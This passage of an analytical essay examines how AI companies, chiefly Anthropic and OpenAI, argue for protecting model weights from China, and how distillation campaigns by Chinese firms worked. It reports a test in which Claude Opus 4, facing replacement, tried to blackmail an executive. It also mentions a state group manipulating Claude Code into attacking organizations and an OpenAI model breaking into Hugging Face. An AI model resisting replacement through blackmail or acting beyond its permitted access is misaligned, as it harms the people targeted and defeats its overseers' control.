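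Anthropic itself has stressed how much China needs chips for running models. In March 2025, it asked the White House to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20, which is worse for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. That September, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the H20 an "essential hardware bottleneck" in his written answers to a House committee, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025). He cited an estimate that it ran models about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C and 20% faster than Nvidia's H100, which the United States had already barred from sale to China. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter of 2025. If they needed these chips to run their own models, they would also need them to run stolen ones.

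Stealing model weights defeats the controls when a small amount of computing is enough to do something valuable, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software. Theft helps much less if a country wants to sell AI services around the world or put millions of AI workers into its economy, because those uses need far more computing. Anthropic describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter," and a thief who had the weights would still have to supply the data center.

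The thief would also fall behind again. Clark estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek had temporarily narrowed the American lead from 18 months to six months with its R1 model. A theft could close such a gap for a while, but the thief would then need chips to build a successor or have to steal again. The best counterargument is that the stolen model could write code and generate training data for the successor. That could save the thief a lot of time, though it would also use chips.

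Anthropic was right that a single theft could seriously damage the controls, but "entire" was too strong, because the controls would still limit how widely China could use the stolen model and how quickly it could improve on it. Anthropic could have made the better argument that each stolen model makes China's chips more useful and each additional chip lets China do more with a stolen model, which is a good reason to protect both chips and weights.

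### The argument before the 2024 election

The companies were linking weight security to competition with other countries well before Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, so they didn't start talking about China to please his administration.

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, with no penalty for breaking them. They promised to invest in security for proprietary and unreleased weights. This wording let Meta sign and still publish its models. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, made similar promises that September, also with no penalty, and The Verge reported that these again included safeguards for weights.

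Four days after the first announcement, Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, urged a Senate subcommittee to "secure the AI supply chain," from the machines that make chips to the trained models on the servers of companies like his. The purpose was to preserve America's lead and keep the technology away from bad actors. He warned that trained models were vulnerable to "export" through cybertheft. Anthropic made largely the same argument to the White House two years later. Its main addition was that a stolen model contains the results of computing that the thief was not allowed to buy.

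Still, Amodei spent more of his six pages on biology than on competition between countries. He said that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out a large biological attack. A bad actor could get such a system, he said, by stealing it, building one, or adapting an open model. He warned against handing the technology to "adversaries who do not share our values," but never named China. BNN Bloomberg (2023) likewise reported his warning about biological weapons before his advice on supply chains.

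Amodei also gave an unusual reason for wanting a lead. He said secure supply chains would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards" on its own companies. He admitted that these standards might substantially slow AI development, and that this might be necessary. In March 2025 Anthropic still wanted the government to require tests if evidence showed critical risks, but it did not mention slowing development.

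Anthropic's position on security standards had softened too. Amodei had told the senators that frontier developers "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards." Anthropic's later submission asked NIST to write standards and the government to offer incentives for following them. The new administration disliked regulation, so Anthropic may have been realistic about what the administration would accept, but incentives were also easier on the company than requirements.

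OpenAI also linked the security of model weights to China before the election. In a July 2024 Washington Post article, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for better security to stop hackers from stealing model weights, as part of keeping a coalition of democracies ahead of authoritarian governments, including China's. The argument therefore did not originate with the election, but the election may help explain why Anthropic named China much more freely in 2025 and wrote so much about American dominance.

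### What the companies have told Congress since

Anthropic's witnesses talked about China often in 2025, but they said little about stolen weights. In June, Jack Clark told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI but also had to make it safe (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). He called AI "a proliferation problem as much as a great power competition problem." Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025) had previewed his message that morning.

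Clark used a safety problem that Anthropic had found in its own model to argue for staying ahead of China. In the experiment he described, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails suggesting that the company would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In some versions of the experiment, it tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said models from every major AI company had behaved similarly in tests, and that this was the kind of risk "we can manage at home, but can't manage it in China."

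He mentioned weights only in an addendum, where he repeated Anthropic's request to restrict exports of some of them. He did not restate any of the eight requests as a program to protect AI companies from theft. When Representative Haley Stevens later asked him in writing about loopholes in export controls, "particularly over semiconductors and model weights," he answered only about chips, discussing the H20, smuggling, and funding for the agency that enforces the controls.

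Chhabra did not mention model theft at a December 2025 hearing on China's challenge to American AI. He told senators that chips and the tools for making them were the most important factor they could control. He also warned that Chinese companies could get around the chip controls by renting computing power in the cloud, using American models over the internet, or setting up subsidiaries in other countries. Model theft would have fit this list, and nine months earlier Anthropic had told the White House that one such theft could harm the entire system.

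Chhabra did describe a real Chinese operation. In September 2025, Anthropic found that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organizations. The AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Graham (2025), another Anthropic employee, testified about the same campaign to the House Homeland Security Committee two weeks after Chhabra's hearing. The spies used Anthropic's product without stealing its weights, so better monitoring of customers would be a more direct response than better weight security.

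The witnesses' silence about theft may have ordinary explanations. Congress was debating chip sales, and the companies had documented cases of misuse and distillation to discuss, but no confirmed public case of a stolen frontier model. A witness might also hesitate to tell senators that a foreign government could steal the company's most valuable asset. Anthropic made its strongest case for protecting weights from China in a submission to the White House, and its witnesses did not press that case in these hearings.

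OpenAI's best-known warning to Congress about Chinese theft concerned distillation rather than stolen model weights. In February 2026 it sent the House China committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of taking its intellectual property this way, as FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) describes.

Members of Congress also bring up China themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed a House committee in April 2026 about models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said afterwards that such meetings help protect American AI development while adversaries like China "seek to gain an advantage by any means." The previous week, members had attended a briefing on jailbroken models, which are a safety problem regardless of who uses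 them.

The White House later became more interested in safety as well. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI's appeal to governments after the Hugging Face break-in did not need China as a reason either, because the intruder was OpenAI's own model.

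## Do the two accounts contradict each other?

Two accounts of the same security measure conflict if they cannot both be true, or if acting on one would defeat the purpose of the other. They differ only in emphasis if the company could add the claims in one paper to the other without taking anything back. Most of the differences between Anthropic's safety policy and its advice to the White House are differences in emphasis, but the two papers' treatments of foreign spies are harder to reconcile.

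### Anthropic's two papers from spring 2025

Anthropic sent its submission to OSTP on March 6, 2025, and revised its Responsible Scaling Policy later that month and again in May. The table compares the policy as it stood that spring with the part of the submission about securing AI companies. Neither document contains a budget, so the last row is an inference from who would do the work.

| | Safety policy | Submission to the White House |
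|---|---|---|
| Thief | Most attackers, including criminals, but not the most capable states | "Bad actors" and adversaries, almost certainly including China |
| Harm | Catastrophe, especially from chemical or biological weapons | Damage to the chip export controls, and use of the models against the United States |
| Models to protect | Those that reach a danger threshold | All frontier models |
| Remedy | Restricted access, monitoring and other controls inside the company | Shared intelligence, faster clearances, federal standards, rewards for secure suppliers |
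| Who acts | Anthropic | Federal agencies, together with the companies |
| Who pays | Anthropic | Taxpayers for the intelligence work and standards; companies for their own security, with federal contracts as a reward |

The two accounts describe compatible thieves, harms and remedies. A single theft could help a terrorist and also weaken the export controls. A company can restrict access to its own servers, but only the government can grant clearances or gather intelligence on foreign spies. Still, the submission's section on security lists eight things the government could do and leaves out what Anthropic had already promised to do itself, so an official who read only that section would not have learned about those promises.

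The papers differ more seriously over which models need protection. Under the safety policy, stronger security could wait until a model came close to a dangerous ability, while the export-control argument holds that a frontier model needs protection as soon as it exists, whether or not it is dangerous. When Anthropic told the White House that the theft of even one frontier model could do great damage, none of its models yet had ASL-3 protections. It first applied them two months later, out of concern about biological weapons. Both papers could be correct about the dangers they describe, but a company that based its security on the White House submission would have acted sooner.

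OpenAI's two papers are easier to reconcile because they contain so little about theft. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 describes unnamed "adversaries", mass deaths or enormous economic damage, and controls that OpenAI would pay for. Lehane's letter, written a month earlier, discusses China, stolen property, and security conditions that foreign data centers would have to meet. The two are compatible because the framework does not exclude state attackers and the letter does not claim that a theft would be a disaster. Google's reply to the White House did not mention weights, so there is nothing to compare.

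### Foreign spies and the ASL-3 standard

Anthropic warned the White House that sophisticated attackers wanted its models. Yet its ASL-3 standard left out the most capable state attackers and, from May 2025, sophisticated insiders and employees working for a state.

The two accounts do not plainly contradict each other, because Anthropic did not present ASL-3 as protection against Chinese intelligence. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals and expectations, Anthropic hopes that ASL-3 will keep its models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it cannot guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers.

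Anthropic could defend the exclusion by pointing out that ASL-3 is meant to prevent mass access to a dangerous model, and that a state is unlikely to post stolen weights online. That is a fair reason to leave states out of a standard about terrorism. But the same standard largely determined how well Anthropic promised to guard its weights against everyone else. Anthropic did not consider damage to the export controls in that decision, even though it thought the damage serious enough to raise with the White House.

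Anthropic could also cite RAND's view that companies probably need the government's help against the most capable states. The two papers would then fit together, since Anthropic asked for help with the attackers it could not handle. However, in its section on security, Anthropic did not tell the White House that its own standard excluded those attackers. Saying so would have strengthened the case for help, but it might also have prompted officials to ask why Anthropic was building models it could not protect, or whether they should require better security instead of rewarding it. This defense also covers only part of the gap, because RAND's view was about SL5, and Anthropic now suggests roughly SL4 for some models across the industry.

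Anthropic is therefore inconsistent in its priorities but not in its factual claims. It told officials that theft by a rival state would be very harmful, but then gave that harm no role in deciding when a model was secure enough.

### Papers that make both arguments

The two arguments merge if a lead over authoritarian countries gives developers time to be careful, as Amodei told senators in 2023. A theft would then endanger safety both by letting the thief run the model without safeguards and by leaving the country that built it less time to make the next model safe.

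In November 2026, Amodei again made both arguments in one essay. He wrote that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he also wrote that developers had to slow down enough to keep AI under control. He wanted the United States to cooperate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for this combination when they negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while guarding their weapon designs from each other.

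Anthropic's most detailed attempt to bring the arguments together is its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals published in June and written mainly for the US federal government. The proposed duties address biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. They would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

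In the passage on security, Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated state actors" were among those who would want the weights, and that even a model that is safe to release is "not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied". This puts the spy and the missing safeguards into one sentence. Its main security proposals were:

- Developers would have to run a security program that covers weights, computing systems and staff, and is stricter where a theft would do more harm.
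- They would have to test their defenses regularly by attacking them, and tell a government agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them.
- They would have to report any theft or malicious alteration of the weights within 15 days of discovering it, or of learning facts that made it reasonable to suspect one.
- They would also watch for distillation, with channels for warning the agency and each other.

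The 15-day limit would apply whether the thief was a Chinese spy, a criminal or an employee, and the part on developers' duties never mentions China. The reports would go to federal agencies and national laboratories but would be exempt from public records laws, so the public might not hear of a theft. Anthropic also wanted fines for companies that failed to report incidents. In March 2025 it had asked only for rewards, so the newer proposal puts much more of the burden on developers, including Anthropic.

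The framework does not solve the problem of foreign spies, though. It does not set a security level or specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop. A company could comply with a program that it considered suitable for the danger but that a foreign intelligence agency could defeat. Anthropic's own safety policy is more specific and suggests SL4.

The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the proposals together with an essay Amodei published the same month, and its headline compared the essay to a cold war playbook. But the article described the same duties, including security for weights, and none of them depended on China. Anthropic had put most of the geopolitics in its chief executive's essay rather than in the rules.

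The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains a harder compromise. In it, Anthropic says it wants safety across the industry without "slowing the AI development of democracies relative to that of autocracies". The word "relative" allows democracies to slow down if China does too, or if export controls hold China back. Anthropic has also promised to publish, by January 15, 2027, either options for governments to control the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish them. If China did not cooperate, a law that slowed American companies would conflict with Anthropic's goal unless export controls slowed China at least as much.

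Weight security makes the compromise easier, though perhaps not by enough. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). If every American developer had waited six weeks to improve its security while Chinese developers carried on, the delay would have used up about a quarter of the American lead, which Lohn estimates at about six months. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the delay would save more of the lead than it used up, on average, only if it cut the chance of such a theft by more than about 25 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from six weeks of work.

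Someone concerned only with the lead would therefore probably oppose an industry-wide delay, while someone also concerned about terrorism and loss of control might accept one in return for a much smaller reduction in risk. A delay by Anthropic alone sets the country back less, because other American companies keep working. Amodei gave both kinds of reason for Anthropic's delay. He wanted to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", in words that Rojas (2026) quotes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

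The term "national security" can also make the two accounts look further apart than they are. Anthropic uses it for more than rivalry between countries, so an official may think of China when the speaker means a model that nobody controls. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called powerful AI possibly the most serious national security threat in a century, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that his discussion of the risks began with AI systems that act deceptively or unpredictably. Anthropic's 2025 submission also included biological weapons tests under the heading of national security.

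OpenAI has published less that joins the two arguments. In a 2024 article, Altman tied weight security to keeping democracies ahead, but when OpenAI later called for security standards, it cited its own model's break-in at Hugging Face. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company told the Financial Times in November 2026 that it treated protecting its technology "as a matter of national importance". That phrase could refer to safety, competition or both.

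### What investors hear

Anthropic began addressing a third audience on October 26, 2026, when it publicly filed its S-1, the document in which a company describes its business and risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) had pointed out in September that Anthropic would have to describe AI's dangers under legal liability. Investors can sue if such a document misstates important facts or omits important facts that the company should have disclosed.

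In the filing, Anthropic makes both arguments and a commercial one. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic described its weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Anthropic also said that people who copied its models, by distillation or other means, could help competitors sell similar products more cheaply, reproduce the models' abilities without its safety controls, and raise national security concerns. This agrees with what Anthropic told its other audiences.

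Anthropic also disclosed, as Constantin reports, that people using false identities had applied to work there and that it expected more to try. It warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they joined. Anthropic was thus warning investors about the kind of insider it had excluded from ASL-3. It still told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly and monitors them for insider risk, and it has hired from American intelligence agencies for this work. But it has not promised in its safety policy that these measures would stop a state's agent.

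A company that can be sued for leaving out a risk will list many risks, including unlikely ones, so the warning about espionage shows little about how likely Anthropic thinks a theft is. Its statements about past events, such as the fake applicants, are better evidence because investors who sue could check them against the company's records. Anthropic also said that strengthening its safeguards against weight theft delayed the start of training for a new frontier model by more than a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

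Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) dates that disclosure to October, five weeks before Amodei's announcement, so it is unclear whether the two concern the same delay. If they do, Anthropic cited only theft to investors but both theft and alignment to the public. It also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and revenue growth.

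Anthropic told officials how export controls on models would help the country, but told investors how they could hurt its business. In March 2025 it asked the White House for export restrictions on certain weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed worldwide export restrictions on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended all customers' access until the restrictions ended. Zhou reports that Anthropic's filing told investors this could happen again. There is some tension between these positions, but a company can consistently want narrow controls on the weights and fear broad ones that shut down its service.

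The S-1 does cover the worst outcomes. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said its models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

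The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk too briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI's ability to improve AI is also a reason for some of the strongest security the policy recommends. The plan and the security measures are compatible, but an investor who heard mostly about the plan could underestimate what the measures might cost.

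Fear of political punishment may also have given Anthropic a motive to talk about China instead of safety in Washington. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its stance on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". But this warning came more than a year and a half after the submission to OSTP and followed a long dispute with the Pentagon, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic feared in March 2025.

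OpenAI may soon have to make similar disclosures. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* named two law firms working on OpenAI's share listing in September 2026.

### When does a tailored message mislead?

Anthropic could argue that its papers are compatible because each gives its audience true information that meets that audience's needs. OSTP had asked how to strengthen American AI, so it was reasonable to answer with intelligence sharing and export controls. Anyone who wanted to know about Anthropic's fears of bioterrorism could read its public safety policy.

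*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026) similarly defends Anthropic against the charge of hypocrisy over two other documents: a draft S-1 that the company confidentially submitted on June 1, 2026, and a paper its research institute published on June 4, which recommended that the world keep the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. The essay points out that Anthropic knew about the filing when it published the paper.

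The usual reply is that a true statement can mislead because of what it leaves out. The US Supreme Court illustrated this in a 2024 securities case, *Macquarie v. Moab*, with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing about it would be a pure omission, but telling the parents that they "had dessert" would be a half-truth that misleads the parents. Securities law doesn't govern advice to the White House, but the comparison suggests a practical test of whether the listener would have acted differently on the full account.

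The two accounts probably do contradict each other on loss of control. An official who thinks only of Chinese spies will want faster American progress, while one who also worries about the models themselves has a reason to require monitoring of them and to be wary of speed. In its section on security, Anthropic addressed loss of control only by proposing a study of "highly agentic models". A study may have been enough in March 2025, when models were much worse at working alone. Anthropic also did not hide the problem from the government. Three months later, Clark told a House committee about Claude's blackmail attempts, though he did not connect the attempts to weight security.

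Leaving out the limits of ASL-3 is harder to excuse. An official choosing between rewards and mandatory standards would want to know that the company asking for rewards had excluded the most capable spies from the threats its own standard covers. The official could have looked this up, but OSTP received thousands of replies, and its staff could hardly compare each one with the respondent's other publications.

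Readers of the safety policy, in turn, did not learn from it that stealing a model below the danger thresholds could weaken the export controls, so they had less reason to ask how well Anthropic guarded such models.

It would be worse if a company changed its actual claims to suit the audience. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, accuses Anthropic's leaders of something close to this. It says they have been very optimistic in public about controlling AI, although the company's own safety writings committed it to acting as if the problem might be very hard. Anthropic's papers contain no comparable reversal on weight theft. The company told officials, safety readers and investors alike that theft was a serious danger, though the thieves and consequences it described varied.

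By June 2026, Anthropic was asking the federal government for laws that covered both theft by states and loss of control, so officials' interests had not forced it to choose one argument. The White House signed its own safety accord with the companies three months later.

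## How did distillation enter the argument about theft?

American companies have published a lot of evidence that Chinese developers distill their models. By 2026, companies and officials often called this theft, although securing the weights does not prevent it.

### From DeepSeek's R1 to an official warning

The accusations began with R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. OpenAI started raising concerns in private soon afterwards, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In a February 12, 2026 memo to the House China committee, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. The memo said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways to reach American models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect the answers automatically, according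 to a Reuters report in The News, a Pakistani newspaper.

On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google said its systems recognized the campaign in real time. The company attributed such campaigns to companies and researchers around the world and did not single out China.

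Anthropic published the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on February 23, 2026. The company found over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities it wanted | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
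| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision, operating a computer | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek, the company OpenAI had accused before Congress, accounted for less than 1% of these exchanges, and MiniMax for nearly 80%.

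The White House joined in on April 23, when OSTP director Michael Kratsios told federal agencies that foreign campaigns were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. On July 22, he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE.

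The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued the strongest official warning on September 8. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also said distillation was the core of the firms' development strategy.

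Some details are wrong or odd. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These problems don't undermine the main accusation, which agrees with what OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. But the agencies may have got much of their evidence from those companies, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than independent evidence would be.

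### What China said

The accused firms have said little. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. In September, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The Chinese government has replied for the Chinese companies. Its embassy called the April memo "pure slander" (PC Gamer). In July the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, the research center that Toner leads). The day after the September warning, the foreign ministry credited China's progress to "self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry called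 distillation a "neutral technical means" and accused the United States of double standards, because American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

At least one American company has distilled a Chinese model. The investment firm Sequoia reports in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at one stage of training its own model. But Moonshot had published that model, so Thinking Machines could do this lawfully and did not need false accounts. The ministry was right that both countries use the technique, but it did not answer the accusation about how Chinese firms got access.

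### How a campaign works

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but a Chinese developer can get around this restriction by buying access from a proxy service that opens many fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. The 16 million exchanges average about 700 per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer.

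The developer then writes prompts aimed at one ability, such as data analysis, and sends tens of thousands of variations. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produced examples for teaching another model to reason. According to the three agencies, Chinese firms also check the replies for signs that an American company has tampered with them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

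Finally, the developer trains its own model to predict the replies. This is cruder than the original technique, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes as teaching one model to match another's probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but ordinary customers mostly see the finished text. Companies can use the original technique on their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained several specialist versions of its V4 model, then used them to teach a combined one.

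Someone who had stolen the weights could use this richer method too, with nobody monitoring the requests or closing accounts. Securing the weights therefore at least keeps a competitor from distilling the model under the best possible conditions.

### How much did it help?

Distillation supplies too little text to replace the first and largest stage of training. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would yield 32 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 20 trillion in the earlier training example. But later stages need much less data, and its quality matters more.

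A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argued in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point. The larger gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and software rewards it for correct ones. A developer needs its own chips for this stage. But Anthropic's evidence suggests that distillation helps here too. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and a distiller can ask a model to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks.

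The American agencies and the companies think distillation matters a great deal. Anthropic said Chinese progress depended on it "in significant part", and Just Security argues that Chinese developers' apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone. The agencies went furthest, calling distillation the core of the Chinese firms' strategy, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those facts show that the firms wanted the data, but not how well they would have done without it.

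Other specialists are more skeptical. Toner told senators in April that there was not enough public information to tell how much distillation had helped Chinese companies, but that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they were keeping up. Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, predicts that ending distillation would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent firms that lack a large parent company's data. The Zyphra researcher thinks that Chinese firms distill mainly because it is much cheaper than paying human experts to write training examples, and that China has plenty of such experts.

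American models are also becoming easier to replace as sources for distillation. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to keep turning to open-weight models, which are now strong and may be easier to distill because developers can modify them. If he is right, even completely preventing the distillation of Claude and GPT would achieve less each year.

None of these writers could measure the effect directly, because only the developer could run the obvious test of training the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. The sceptics' view seems more plausible to me than the agencies', because distillation is only part of the training process and has substitutes.

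### Why the remedies differ

Google pointed out that spies used to break into companies to steal their technology, but that a competitor can now try to copy a model's abilities through access the company sells. RAND's cap on outgoing data would barely slow distillation, because the model's answers have to get out even under the strictest weight security. At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would take up roughly 130 gigabytes of text. Under the example cap of one megabyte per second, a three-terabyte file would take five weeks to leave, but all that text could leave in about a day and a half.

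Companies therefore have to scrutinize their customers. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which distillers had exploited most often. It also built software to recognize repetitive prompts and groups of accounts that act together. The three agencies advised companies to look for subscriptions with suspiciously heavy use and for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits.

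The agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Google says it already has defenses that can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. An honest customer whom the company wrongly suspects could get poor answers and never learn why. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate work.

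Account checks do little if a developer buys records of other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to stop than direct querying. Governments can also threaten sanctions, as the United States did in July, but sanctions punish a company only after it has the data, and officials must first identify the right company.

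Sharing information is the remedy that most clearly helps against both distillation and weight theft. A distiller can spread its requests across several AI companies and cloud providers so that none of them sees the whole campaign. Toner favored sharing threat intelligence partly because it also helps companies resist other threats, and she warned against neglecting those threats to concentrate on distillation.

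### Extraction, attack or theft?

In the same report, Google called distillation "a method of intellectual property theft", acknowledged that it has legitimate uses, and mentioned that its own cloud business offers it to customers. Anthropic wrote of "attacks" and said the Chinese firms had acted "illicitly", but it also called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". Both companies objected to unauthorized use by competitors, a qualification that terms like "distillation attack" make easy to miss.

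Politicians and journalists often went further than the documents they were discussing. After OpenAI complained of free-riding, NDTV reported that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had described the Chinese Communist Party's methods as "steal, copy, and kill", and FDD wrote that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of stealing. The Senate hearing at which Toner testified was titled "Stealth Stealing". Kratsios wrote about extracting capabilities, but Axios headlined its article *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). When the three agencies accused Chinese firms of malicious extraction and breaking terms of use, Defense One published *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), and CyberScoop added the word "illegally".

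The State Department also told American diplomats in a cable to raise Chinese efforts "to steal intellectual property" from AI laboratories, according to a Reuters report cited in an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis argues that Washington had extended an older story about Chinese theft to cover distillation.

The best reason to treat distillation and weight theft together is that both can spread a model's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI made this point in its memo, citing biology and chemistry, and Anthropic said that models built through illicit distillation were unlikely to keep the original safeguards. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found Chinese research that used distilled models, or proposed using them, for surveillance, military and cyber operations. Anthropic also argued that distillation undermines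 export controls, much as it had said of stolen weights in March 2025. Its February post therefore combined the safety and national security arguments for a public audience.

Distillation is not fully comparable to theft, even on safety. Someone who steals a model's weights can train away its refusals, but a distiller gets only the model's outputs, which refusals and classifiers still limit to some extent. The abilities in Anthropic's table are mostly coding and reasoning, which could help a hacker but fall far short of instructions for a biological weapon.

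Those who object to the word "theft" also distinguish breaking into a computer from breaking a contract. But Toner thought that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could perhaps count as improperly acquiring trade secrets. In *The Distillation Panic*, Lambert (2026) wanted to separate ordinary distillation, which every laboratory uses, from jailbreaking, false identities and other abuse of access. He warned that confusing the two was already influencing bills in Congress and an executive order.

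Confusing distillation with weight theft can make weight theft look well documented, although no case has been publicly confirmed. Anthropic's February post did not mention weights, so the company was not using those 16 million exchanges to justify protecting them. But an official who hears both practices called "theft" could still take the exchanges as proof that current weight security is failing, and pay for isolated networks that would not have prevented them.

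The campaigns are better evidence of motive, because they suggest that Chinese developers want American capabilities and will break rules to get them. Opening false accounts is still a much smaller step than breaking into a data center. Cheap distillation may even reduce the temptation to steal weights. If American companies block it, stolen weights would become more valuable to the firms that had relied on it, and the case for protecting weights would grow stronger.

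## Do the companies act as if they believe it?

Anthropic expects its weights to become more tempting to thieves as it closes the easier routes to its models' abilities. It made this forecast in its second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A company that believes this should be willing to give up some speed or revenue to protect its weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so. But neither is as secure as its own arguments imply it should be, and Anthropic has twice loosened its promises before they became hard to keep.

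### Costs the companies accepted

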